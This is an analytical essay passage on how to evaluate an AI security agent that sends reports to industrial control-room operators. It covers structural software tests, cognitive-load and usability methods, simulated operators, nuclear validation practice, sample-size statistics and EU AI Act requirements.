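Permission gates use fixed rules to block dangerous incoming requests and unsafe outgoing advice, and they prevent any agent from changing the plant without explicit authorisation. The system also logs the agents' messages and reasoning traces so that people can later reconstruct what happened.

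### What the tests measured

The researchers tested the design with assertions, statements about the output that a program can mark true or false. For example, the agents had to notice a command that could change a controller's settings without proof of who had sent it, and rate the risk correctly. They also had to cite the right part of the industrial security standard IEC 62443 and refuse a request to raise the reactor's coolant temperature above its limit. A session succeeded only if every assertion held. The researchers ran 25 sessions for each combination of model and fleet size.

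| Model | Reactors | Success rate | Time to report | Part spent on the safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0.96 | 58.4 s | 9.2 s |
| | 2 | 0.93 | 82.1 s | 13.5 s |
| | 3 | 0.91 | 115.6 s | 18.2 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0.92 | 35.2 s | 7.8 s |
| | 2 | 0.89 | 51.4 s | 11.2 s |
| | 3 | 0.86 | 74.8 s | 14.5 s |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 0.84 | 18.7 s | 6.5 s |
| | 2 | 0.78 | 26.5 s | 8.9 s |
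| | 3 | 0.72 | 39.1 s | 11.3 s |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the individual figures are out of date. The trade-off between speed and accuracy, and the decline in both as the fleet grows, may hold for longer.

Five of the nine success rates don't fit the method, and the paper doesn't explain why. With 25 sessions that either pass or fail, each rate has to be a multiple of 0.04, so 0.88 and 0.92 are possible but 0.91 is not. Counting each reactor separately would produce 75 results for a fleet of three, and 68 successes out of 75 rounds to 0.91, but that wouldn't explain the 0.86 for three reactors or the 0.93 for two. Perhaps the researchers gave partial credit, although their definition of success rules it out.

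The samples are also small. A true success rate from about 80% to nearly 100% could plausibly produce 24 successes in 25 sessions. For three reactors, the best model had roughly 23 successes and the worst had roughly 18. If the two models were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

The time to report is measured from a person's request, not from an alert. At the waterworks, the sensor raised its alert at 02:14 without anybody asking, so any delay before the agents started work would add to the measured time. The researchers set no time limit, so 115.6 seconds is neither a pass nor a fail.

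The agents also seem to have had little to read. With three reactors, the input averaged about 470 tokens per reactor, or perhaps 350 words (a token is a word or part of one). A real plant's logs for one night would be far longer.

Rodiles Delgado and colleagues write that they "evaluated structurally" the features meant to help people, such as the logs and the escalation to a supervisor, and they leave operators' cognitive load to later work. That is a reasonable limit for a first study. But none of the assertions they describe checks whether a log is complete or whether a serious finding reaches a person, so even the structural evidence for those features is mostly a description of the design.

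They also conclude that the auditor and the fixed rules ensure that human operators remain the final decision-makers, which their tests don't show. An approval gate can prevent any action until somebody presses "approve", but an operator who approves everything without reading it has left the decision to the agent.

### What a software test can settle

More thorough tests of the same kind could establish quite a lot:

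| Feature | What a software test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | No command reaches the plant without approval | Whether the operator checks the evidence first |
| Log | It contains every message and action | Whether anyone can find the entry that matters during an attack |
| Delivery | Reports arrive within a set time | Whether the operator opens and understands them |
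| Risk rating | It matches the answer key | Whether the operator acts on it |
| Stated doubt | Uncertain findings come with a question | Whether operators doubt the right reports |

The tests in the middle column matter because an operator can't question a finding that never arrives. But a design could pass all of them and still fail in the control room, for instance if its reports are complete and on time but all arrive while the operator is on the telephone.

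### Why the design doesn't determine the load

Suppose the shortened report about pump 3 arrives at two waterworks with identical software. At one, an operator with ten years' experience is watching a full reservoir and knows which contractors work at night. At the other, a trainee is filling a reservoir to a deadline while talking to staff at a substation. Every structural test would give the same result at both sites, but the trainee has to look up facts that the experienced operator already knows, while keeping track of the deadline and the conversation.

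Cognitive load therefore depends on the person, the task and the moment as well as the design, so nobody can work it out by examining the design alone.

*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports an experiment in which people at a workplace for assisting automated vehicles did a main task and a secondary task together. Making the secondary task harder raised their NASA-TLX scores sharply, with an effect size of 0.695 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores also differed between main tasks, though the published statistics imply an effect of only about 0.1. Load also depends on the person. In the Australian grid training, two operators in the same exercise gave load ratings that moved in opposite directions after the attack was discovered.

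A designer may need to know only which of two designs is easier. They could choose that design without testing operators, but only if people agree about which one is easier. Trainees and experts would agree, for example, if trainees rated everything 20 points higher than experts did, because the same design would be easier for both groups.

People don't always agree on which version of a task is harder. In *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each did one of three kinds of computer task, which had an easy version and two harder ones. In the email task, one harder version had more details to extract and the other buried them in cluttered text. People found the extra details slightly harder on average, but 16 of the 54 ranked the two versions the opposite way. In an online shopping task, 11 of 54 disagreed with the average ranking. Some of these reversals are probably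 noise, since each person rated each version only once and every version had a different story, but they are still a reason to doubt that one ranking will suit a whole control room.

The argument has limits, because some designs are bad for almost everybody. A designer doesn't need an experiment to choose one clear page over 14 pages of reasoning trace, and 24 reports an hour that take four minutes each to read will overload any operator who has to read them all. A designer can therefore tell from a design's structure that the load will be too high, but not that it will be acceptable.

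### Guidelines, task analysis and walkthroughs

Several methods consider the operator more closely without involving one. The simplest is a guideline check, in which a reviewer compares the display with written rules, such as that messages should use the control room's own names for equipment. This check would have caught the cluttered report that never mentioned pump 3. But a report can follow every rule about wording and still give the operator the wrong facts for the decision.

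Task analysis addresses that problem by listing each step of the work, with the information and time it needs. Suppose reading the report takes 2 minutes, telephoning the day shift takes 4, finding out what else uses the laptop's connection takes 5, and approving the block takes 1. The total is 12 of the 23 minutes before the pumps have to stop. That looks like enough time, but the times are guesses and the day shift may not answer. More usefully, the analyst has to ask where the operator would find out what else uses the connection, and may discover that no display shows it.

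Experts can also inspect the interface. In a heuristic evaluation, they look for violations of general design principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, they go through a task step by step, asking whether a user would know what to do next. *Comparison of usability evaluation methods for a health information system* tested both on hospital nursing software. The heuristic evaluation found 104 separate problems and the walkthrough found 24. The problems found by the walkthrough were more severe on average, but the heuristic evaluation found more major ones, 33 versus 12.

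### How well does inspection predict users' problems?

Several evaluators together find more usability problems than one does alone. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) found in four experiments that individual evaluators identified only 20% to 51% of the problems. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) summarises this early research as showing that five evaluators can find 55% to 90%.

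That is a large improvement, but smaller than it would be if the evaluators missed problems independently. If each found 20%, all five would miss a given problem 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), so together they would find 67%. If each found half, together they would find 97%. The actual range is lower, probably because experts tend to miss the same hidden problems.

For an agent's reports, it matters more whether the experts find the problems that users go on to have. In *Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support*, experts and users separately evaluated software that advises doctors on preventing blood clots after brain injuries:

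| Who found the issue | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Users only | 43 |
| Experts only | 17 |
| Both | 6 |

The experts predicted only 6 of the 49 issues (12%) found in tests with users. Only the user tests found issues rated severe or catastrophic. The most common issues in those tests included a lack of supporting evidence, whereas the experts mostly found problems such as inconsistent formatting. This comparison is probably the most relevant one for an agent that reports to operators, because the software gives advice to users with specialist knowledge.

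Other studies report better results for inspection. In a table, *A combination of two methods for evaluating the usability*, a study of a hospital information system, shows that experts found 106 (41%) of the 260 problems that emerged when users thought aloud, although its text gives only 45 shared problems. Maguire and Isherwood's website study, *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods*, found nearly five times as many individual problems by heuristic evaluation as by user testing, though those from user testing were slightly more severe on average.

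Problems that only experts find may still be real. A short user test may never reach the screen that matters in a rare emergency, while an expert can inspect it directly. Like a single expert, a single user is also unlikely to find every problem. In *Active Involvement of End-Users in an EHR Procurement Process*, health workers tried three electronic record systems, and on average about 60% of the problems were each found by only one participant.

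Language models can now do some of this inspection, with similar weaknesses. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) found that 24.3% of the issues the model reported were false positives, and recommends using it alongside human experts. None of these studies involved an attack on a control room, so the percentages may not apply to one. The studies also count usability problems, which doesn't show how much cognitive load remains after those problems are fixed.

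### Simulated operators

A simulated operator is a program that imitates a person using the system. Using one is the most ambitious way to evaluate a design without real operators, because the simulation can include the task and some facts about the person.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, tried to predict how long people take to find and check values on a simulated nuclear control display. Their model adds up the time for visual search, moving the mouse and thinking, plus extra time when a target is both hard to spot and similar to its neighbours. They fitted the model separately for students and operators, which suggests that the display alone doesn't determine the time.

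On steps not used to build the model, its average error was 3.17 seconds, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.66. Some errors were much larger. On one step, the model predicted 11.1 seconds, but students took an average of 2.3.

The bigger problem is that the parts of the formula are hard to interpret. For an operator on a typical hard step, the published values give 0.8 seconds for search, 10.5 for moving the mouse, almost nothing for thinking and 0.6 for the extra term. Moving a mouse about 800 pixels doesn't take ten seconds, so that term probably includes time spent reading or checking. A model can therefore predict the total time fairly well and still be a poor guide to mental effort.

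Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*, predicted load more directly. They trained a language model, WELLA, on NASA-TLX ratings from real reactor operators. Given a description of the plant's state and a person's job, it predicts that person's score. Its R² was 0.90 to 0.96 for three reactor operators, but only 0.42 for the operator of the plant's secondary loop and 0.38 for the shift supervisor. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

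Those high figures warrant caution because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept the test cases out of the training data. If they didn't, the model may have partly memorised the answers. The researchers blame the poor supervisor result on a vague job description, which said only that the supervisor coordinates the control room. They may be right, but coordination is also harder to describe in advance than looking after two reactors, and handling an agent's security reports involves a lot of coordination.

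### NuHF-Claw

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts a simulated operator inside a support system for nuclear control rooms. The simulation uses ACT-R, an established computer model of the mind that represents seeing, remembering and moving as a series of timed steps. Other software converts the written procedure into a sequence of clicks, and ACT-R simulates a person following it.

The system then estimates the chance that the operator will run out of time. It assumes that the required time follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow results, and it takes the median from the simulation and sets the spread at 0.28. If the simulated median for dealing with the pump 3 report were 15 minutes and the operator had 23, the chance of running out of time would be about 6%. If the true median were 18 minutes, the chance would be 19%. Underestimating the median by three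 minutes would therefore make the estimated risk about a third of the true risk.

A separate language model estimates the chance of a thinking error, and a safety gate combines the two risks. When the combined risk is low, the system may help with minor navigation. When it is high, or the operator seems overloaded, the system can only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for approval. This protects the operator's authority, but it also gives an overloaded person another explanation to read and another decision to make, and a simulation without operators can't show whether that helps.

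NuHF-Claw also predicts NASA-TLX scores by role. In a simulated emergency, it gave the first reactor operator 55.8 and the other two 33.3 and 36.7. The first operator's score is an unweighted average. The system rated that operator's mental demand, time pressure and effort at the maximum of 100, but low values on the other scales brought the average down. The paper doesn't explain how the system converts simulated steps and times into a frustration rating.

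There is little evidence that these predictions match real people. The methods section describes three graduate students who each spent 20 to 40 minutes on a structured reactor shutdown procedure, but the discussion mentions six participants. Six may be correct, because the paper reports about three hours of data and three students could have produced at most two. Both numbers are tiny samples, and the procedure did not involve an attack.

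Xiao and colleagues say that NASA-TLX questionnaires confirmed the predicted load, but they don't report how closely the two agreed. They also report an R² above 0.9 without saying which data it comes from. This value resembles WELLA's earlier result for the same three roles, so it may not be a test of the ACT-R simulation. They report no comparison with people working without NuHF-Claw, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces load or errors.

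### Where simulated load goes wrong

Kuo and colleagues ran a much better check, although their tasks were ordinary office and web work. They asked AI agents to predict the NASA-TLX scores of their 162 participants and published both sets of results. The most accurate agents imagined being a person and carried out the task before rating it. These are their average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

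| Task and version | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Email, easy | 48.0 | 9.5 |
| Email, more details to extract | 52.9 | 15.4 |
| Email, cluttered text | 51.4 | 18.6 |
| Shopping, easy | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Shopping, more conditions to meet | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Shopping, information hard to find | 33.5 | 25.1 |

The agents correctly rated both harder versions above the easy one, but in the shopping task they picked the wrong version as the hardest. They also reversed the order in the email task, though there the difference between people's average ratings was small enough to be chance. Two other AI models made the same reversal in the email task, so it isn't specific to one model. In a third task, solving a mystery with a chatbot, the agents got the order right.

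The email scores show that people needed far more effort to read a document and write a reply than the agents predicted, perhaps because language models read cluttered text easily. This is a particular concern for security reports, because a designer who relied on such agents might conclude that a long report was easy to read. Statistical correction can bring the predicted scores closer to people's, but it needs ratings from real people and can't fix a ranking that the agents have reversed.

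Kuo and colleagues advise using simulation to compare a design with its earlier version, but caution against using it to choose between two different changes. They conclude that simulated users can't yet fully replace human participants. Simulation could help a control room discard poor drafts of a report, but it would be a bad way to choose between the final two drafts.

### What structural evaluation does well

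Structural tests are still useful in their own right because they answer different questions from tests with operators. Some of those questions are unsuitable for a test with operators. For example, researchers should not use a real reactor to test whether an agent refuses to overheat it. In a simulation, they can send the agent hundreds of dangerous requests, including ones that an exercise would not have time for.

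Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If a gate blocks every forbidden command in 25 sessions, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. After 300 sessions without a failure, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues estimate a cost of about 2 US cents per agent run for three reactors with Claude Opus 4.1, so a few hundred more sessions would probably cost less than a day of simulator time with a crew. Evaluators can also rerun the tests after every software update, which would be impractical if operators had to come back each time.

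A single failed structural test can also be enough reason to delay operator trials. If a command reaches pump 3 without approval, the company should fix the gate before inviting operators to try the system. It should also first fix missing log entries and reports that don't name the pump. Otherwise, operators will use scarce simulator time to find faults that a program could have found overnight.

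## What does a test with operators add, and how is one run?

A test with operators shows whether people make the right decisions quickly enough with the information a design gives them. The nuclear industry runs such tests in addition to checking designs on paper, and its method is a good starting point for testing a supervisory agent.

### Verification and validation

NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing control rooms, separates verification from validation. Reviewers compare the design with written requirements during verification, and trained crews use the design in a simulator during validation.

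Verification has two steps. In task support verification, reviewers check that the displays, alarms and controls provide everything the task analysis says operators need. They record a discrepancy if a reading is missing or not precise enough. They also record one if a display serves no task, because clutter distracts people. In design verification, they compare each display with human-factors guidelines and record any departure as a discrepancy.

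After the designers fix the significant discrepancies, they run an integrated system validation, which tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together. NUREG-0711 also calls for one when a change to an existing plant may alter the operators' tasks or workload. An agent that interrupts operators with security reports would probably meet that condition in a nuclear plant.

Under the guide, a fair test should include scenarios with instrument failures, sudden busy periods after quiet ones, and problems that no procedure fully covers. Textbook accidents and scenarios expected to end well shouldn't dominate. The people running the validation can't have helped design the system, and the participants can't be designers or crews chosen for their skill.

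The company also has to state a criterion for each measure before the test. It uses pass/fail measures to judge whether the design is acceptable and diagnostic measures to help explain what went wrong. A criterion can come from an engineering requirement (such as stopping the pumps by 02:40), expert judgement, or the results of one existing system or many earlier ones.

Comparing the agent with an existing system is especially useful for cognitive load, because there is no agreed score for overload. A water company can require that operators report no more load with the agent than with their present display.

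### What validation found at NuScale

The American company NuScale designed a plant in which six licensed operators would run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's safety evaluation of the design, says that NuScale had closed nearly all the discrepancies found in verification before it ran the validation in 2018. The 22 participants were nine formerly licensed operators, eight people with other operating experience and five engineers who had never operated a plant.

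The validation still found problems. Chowdhury (2019) describes the most serious one in *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC*. In one scenario, the crew had 15 minutes to declare an emergency action level, the official rating of how serious an event is. Both crews that ran the scenario failed this criterion.

The NRC's auditors compared the control-room display with the chart crews use for the declaration and found that the display contained all the necessary information. The earlier verification of the display was therefore correct, but having the information on a screen didn't ensure that a busy crew would use it in time.

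NuScale blamed the failures partly on artefacts of the test. It also argued that the failures had not made the plant less safe, because the crews had dealt with the underlying event. The auditors accepted this but worried that operators might not carry out the emergency plan in a more serious event. A control room could have the same problem during an attack if the operators keep the plant safe but call the security team too late.

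The proposed remedy was better training at future plants, and nobody tested whether it worked. The auditors thought repeating the scenario with the same crews would have little value, because the crews now knew that the declaration mattered. A company that plans to fix problems and test again should therefore keep some operators out of the first test.

### A test for the waterworks agent

The test below is an invented example for a large water company. It compares three conditions:

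- The present display, with a telephone call from the security team whenever the team would normally make one.
- The same display and the agent's full report, with the reasoning trace.
- The same display and the short report, with links to the records and the trace.

The test needs the telephone call because otherwise it would compare the agent with a control room that has no security team. Reports should also take as long to arrive as they would in service. If the agent needs two and a half minutes to investigate an alert, a simulator that shows the report immediately will make the agent look better than it is.

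Each operator works one three-hour session in each condition while also running the simulated pumps and reservoirs. A session contains 12 events, or four an hour:

| Event | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | 3 | 1: it says a contractor is working late |
| Ordinary fault | 3 | 1: it blames an intruder for a broken sensor |
| False alarm | 3 | 1: it calls an authorised login hostile |

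In the present-display sessions, operators face comparable events without the agent's opinion, which shows how often they would make the same mistakes on their own. If operators follow 40% of the agent's wrong verdicts but make the equivalent mistake in 15% of cases without it, the agent accounts for about 25 percentage points of the 40%.

The agent's error rate in this test is deliberately high, at one in four reports. If only one report in 50 were wrong, each operator would need to work through about 150 reports to encounter three errors. The test can compare how well operators catch errors in each type of report, but it can't predict how many they will catch in a year of normal work.

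### Order and scoring

Operators learn during the test, so the order of the conditions has to vary. In the Idaho pilot, the crew always did the true-display runs first, which mixed the effect of the displays with the effect of practice.

Operators can work through the three conditions in six different orders. The company also needs three sets of events, so that no operator sees the same attack twice. It should rotate the sets between conditions in case one set is easier than the others. Six orders and three rotations make 18 combinations, so 36 operators would put two people in each.

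*Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators’ Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) reports a study at Halden with a similar design. Licensed operators answered questions about a simulated reactor using their workstation displays, a large overview display, or both. Each operator worked in all three conditions, in an order that varied between crews.

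Varying the order doesn't remove every carry-over effect. An operator who has read several full reports may learn which evidence to look for, and then do better with the current display than a colleague who has never seen the agent. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this, but leaves only 12 people in each condition.

The company should write down how it will score each outcome before the first session:

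| Outcome | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Share of the 12 events in which the operator takes an action that experts listed beforehand, before a set deadline |
| Time | From the start of the event, not the arrival of the report, to the first correct action |
| Load | Unweighted NASA-TLX after each session |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the plant and about which readings may be false, in separate runs |
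| Reliance | Share of right verdicts and share of wrong verdicts that the operator follows |

The experts who score the decisions should work from logs and recordings that don't reveal which report the operator saw. Blocking the laptop would be wrong in some attacks, so following the agent and deciding correctly need separate scores.

Situation awareness will probably be the hardest thing to measure. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes the final validation of Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor, in which six licensed crews ran scenarios planned to last three to six hours. The researchers paused the simulator and asked operators about their next task. One might answer "power increase up to 5%" and another "open valve No. 1". Both answers were correct, but it was hard to tell whether the operators understood the situation the same way. Pausing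 slightly earlier or later could also change the correct answers. A pilot with a few other operators would reveal such problems before the real test.

The company should also choose one main outcome before the test. If an agent has no effect on any of eight independent measures, there is a 34% chance that at least one will differ significantly at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁸). In this test, the main outcome is whether operators decide correctly, compared between the short report and the full one.

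### How many operators?

The number of operators depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each person uses only one type of report, the number needed in each group is approximately:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference the test should detect, d, is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. For a medium effect, d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 people in each group. A small correction, needed because the standard deviation has to be estimated, raises this to 64 in each group, or 128 in total.

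If each person uses both reports, the test uses the difference between that person's two scores, and the formula no longer has the factor of 2. The test then needs 32 people, or 34 after the correction. But d is now measured in standard deviations of those differences, so a d of 0.5 isn't the same number of points as before.

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* illustrates this. It gives the same average NASA-TLX scores as the student experiment in which automation either waited for approval or went ahead by itself, and it adds their standard deviations, about 15 points in one condition and 16 in the other. The published test result implies that the differences between each person's two scores had a standard deviation of only about 11.5. That spread is smaller because people who gave high ratings in one condition tended to give high ratings in the other.

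| Design | People needed | Smallest difference it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Each person uses one report | 128 | 7.7 points |
| Each person uses both reports | 34 | 5.7 points |

The second design can detect a smaller difference with about a quarter of the people. The students' scores differed by 3.2 points, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 people rather than 35. The lack of a significant result therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of automation were equally demanding.

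The same caution applies to the two Halden studies that Fernandes and colleagues report. Each had 12 or 13 operators, and neither found a significant difference in accuracy between the displays. A study with 12 people can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The researchers nevertheless interpret lower accuracy with one combination of displays as a possible sign of overload. That idea is reasonable to test, but these studies don't establish it.

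For the waterworks, 36 operators are enough to detect a medium effect in the main comparison. If the company treated all three comparisons between conditions as equally important, it would need about 45 operators, because each comparison would have to meet a stricter significance level.

Showing that the short report does no harm takes even more operators. Suppose operators decide correctly in about 80% of events. With 12 events in a session, chance would make the difference between a person's two scores vary with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 points in correct decisions, the company would need nearly 70 operators. With 36, it could rule out only losses of more than about 7 points. It might find that the short report lowers the load but be unable to tell whether it causes a few extra errors.

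Even the smaller test would take 324 hours of operators' time, not counting training. A company with ten operators can't do it alone. It could share the test with other water companies, drop one of the conditions, or run a small validation and state how little that proves.

### What ten successes out of ten prove

Suppose ten operators each face one serious attack with the agent's help and all ten handle it correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5% when p is 26%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 26%, or roughly one attack in four.

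| Attempts, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At Olkiluoto, three crews ran each scenario. Even if all three had met every criterion in a scenario, that result alone would have been compatible with a failure rate above 60%. The engineers had other reasons to think the true rate was far lower, including the crews' training and years of design work, but the number of successes adds little to these.

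Small validations are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a flaw would make half of all crews fail, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that ten crews would all succeed. Even NuScale's two failures were informative, because if fewer than 22% of crews would have missed the declaration, the chance of both crews missing it was below 5%.

A test with operators can miss rare errors. The NRC noted that NuScale's crews made no apparent errors of commission, meaning wrong actions rather than omitted ones, but accepted that such errors were unlikely to show up in so small a test. For an agent's reports, the equivalent might be blocking a connection that carries the readings from several pumps. An operator might do that once in 200 reports, so a company could run a good validation without seeing it.

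### Can students stand in for operators?

Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than operators, but they lack the knowledge that operators use to fill gaps in a report. Students in an experiment could therefore do better with the full report even when operators would do better with the short one.

Rancor is a simplified reactor simulator from Idaho National Laboratory that newcomers can learn quickly. Researchers have had both students and licensed operators run it to find out how far results from students can replace results from operators. Such comparisons can show whether a harder task affects both groups in the same way. They are weaker evidence about a full control room, because the simplified plant leaves out much of what operators know and students don't.

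Watkins and colleagues describe a related approach at the NRC's test facility, which developed its methods in three experiments with novices and then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. In that check, a former operator on the research team acted as the crew's supervisor. Real crews can reach a good result in many ways, which makes their performance hard to compare, and a supervisor from the research team keeps their approaches similar. But a test with a scripted supervisor can't show how a real one would respond to an agent's report.

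A licence isn't enough either. In one of the Halden studies, some operators from boiling-water reactors worked on a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. They took about twice as long per question as colleagues from pressurised-water plants, a difference of about 10 seconds. For the waterworks test, an experienced operator from another company might be closer to a student than the job title suggests.

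### Stress, suspicion and changing software

Operators know that a simulated attack can't hurt anyone. In one scenario at Olkiluoto, a telephone call was supposed to make the crew leave the control room and take over from a remote station. Leitner and Miller report that some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others didn't want to leave at all, because the researchers had trouble conveying how dangerous the situation was. Noise, smoke alarms and night shifts can add pressure, but operators in a simulator don't have to worry about their families or their jobs. An operator who calmly reads the whole report in the test may skip most of it in a real attack.

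Participants also expect attacks during a test. An operator who sees four in three hours will check reports more carefully than one who has seen none in four years, so the test will probably underestimate complacency. NUREG-0711 warns that people may also try harder because somebody is watching, or give the answers they think the researchers want.

Operators who know they are in a test may be looking for security events. One partial remedy is to add a single event to a routine training day about something else, and explain afterwards. This tests whether operators notice the event when they aren't looking for one. It works only once or twice before operators hear about it from each other.

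The company may also replace the AI model after the test. A new version could write longer reports or sound more certain, even if its verdicts are more accurate. The test results would then apply to reports that operators no longer receive. Even the same version may describe an event differently from one run to the next, so the researchers should record the agent's reports beforehand and give every operator the same ones. They would need separate live runs to test what happens when an operator asks the agent for more information.

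The company should keep the tested version in service until it has checked the next one. It can run the 36 test events through the new version overnight and compare the verdicts, proposed actions, length and stated doubt with those in the old reports. If only a few words have changed, a new operator test is probably unnecessary. If the new version proposes actions where the old one only presented evidence, the operator's task has changed, and the company should test again with operators.

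### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The article sets no limit on cognitive load and doesn't explicitly require a trial with operators.

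Article 9 comes closer to requiring a trial with operators, because providers must test against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. A provider that takes Article 14 seriously has good reason to run such a trial, though some providers might argue that software tests are enough.

It is less clear whether these articles apply to a security agent. The Act lists AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create obligations.

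An agent that only reports suspicious logins would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The agent at the waterworks does more, because it proposes restoring the pressure limit that protects pump 3 and the pipes. The same recital gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component, so a provider that called this agent "solely" a cybersecurity tool would be taking a legal risk.

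The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

Nuclear rules are stricter about control rooms but contain little about AI agents. US regulations require a control-room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", and NRC staff use the guidance in NUREG-0711 to judge whether a design does. The guidance dates from 2012 and doesn't mention language models, but its method would suit an agent that reports to operators. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles for AI, which discuss human factors but aren't binding.

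Regulators can also approve a design before it has been tested with operators. In its review of NuScale's newer US460 design, the NRC accepted the process for designing the control room before the human-factors design was complete. Later inspections and tests must confirm the results. This is a sensible way to review a plant years before anyone builds it, but the approval is not evidence of how operators will perform with the finished displays.
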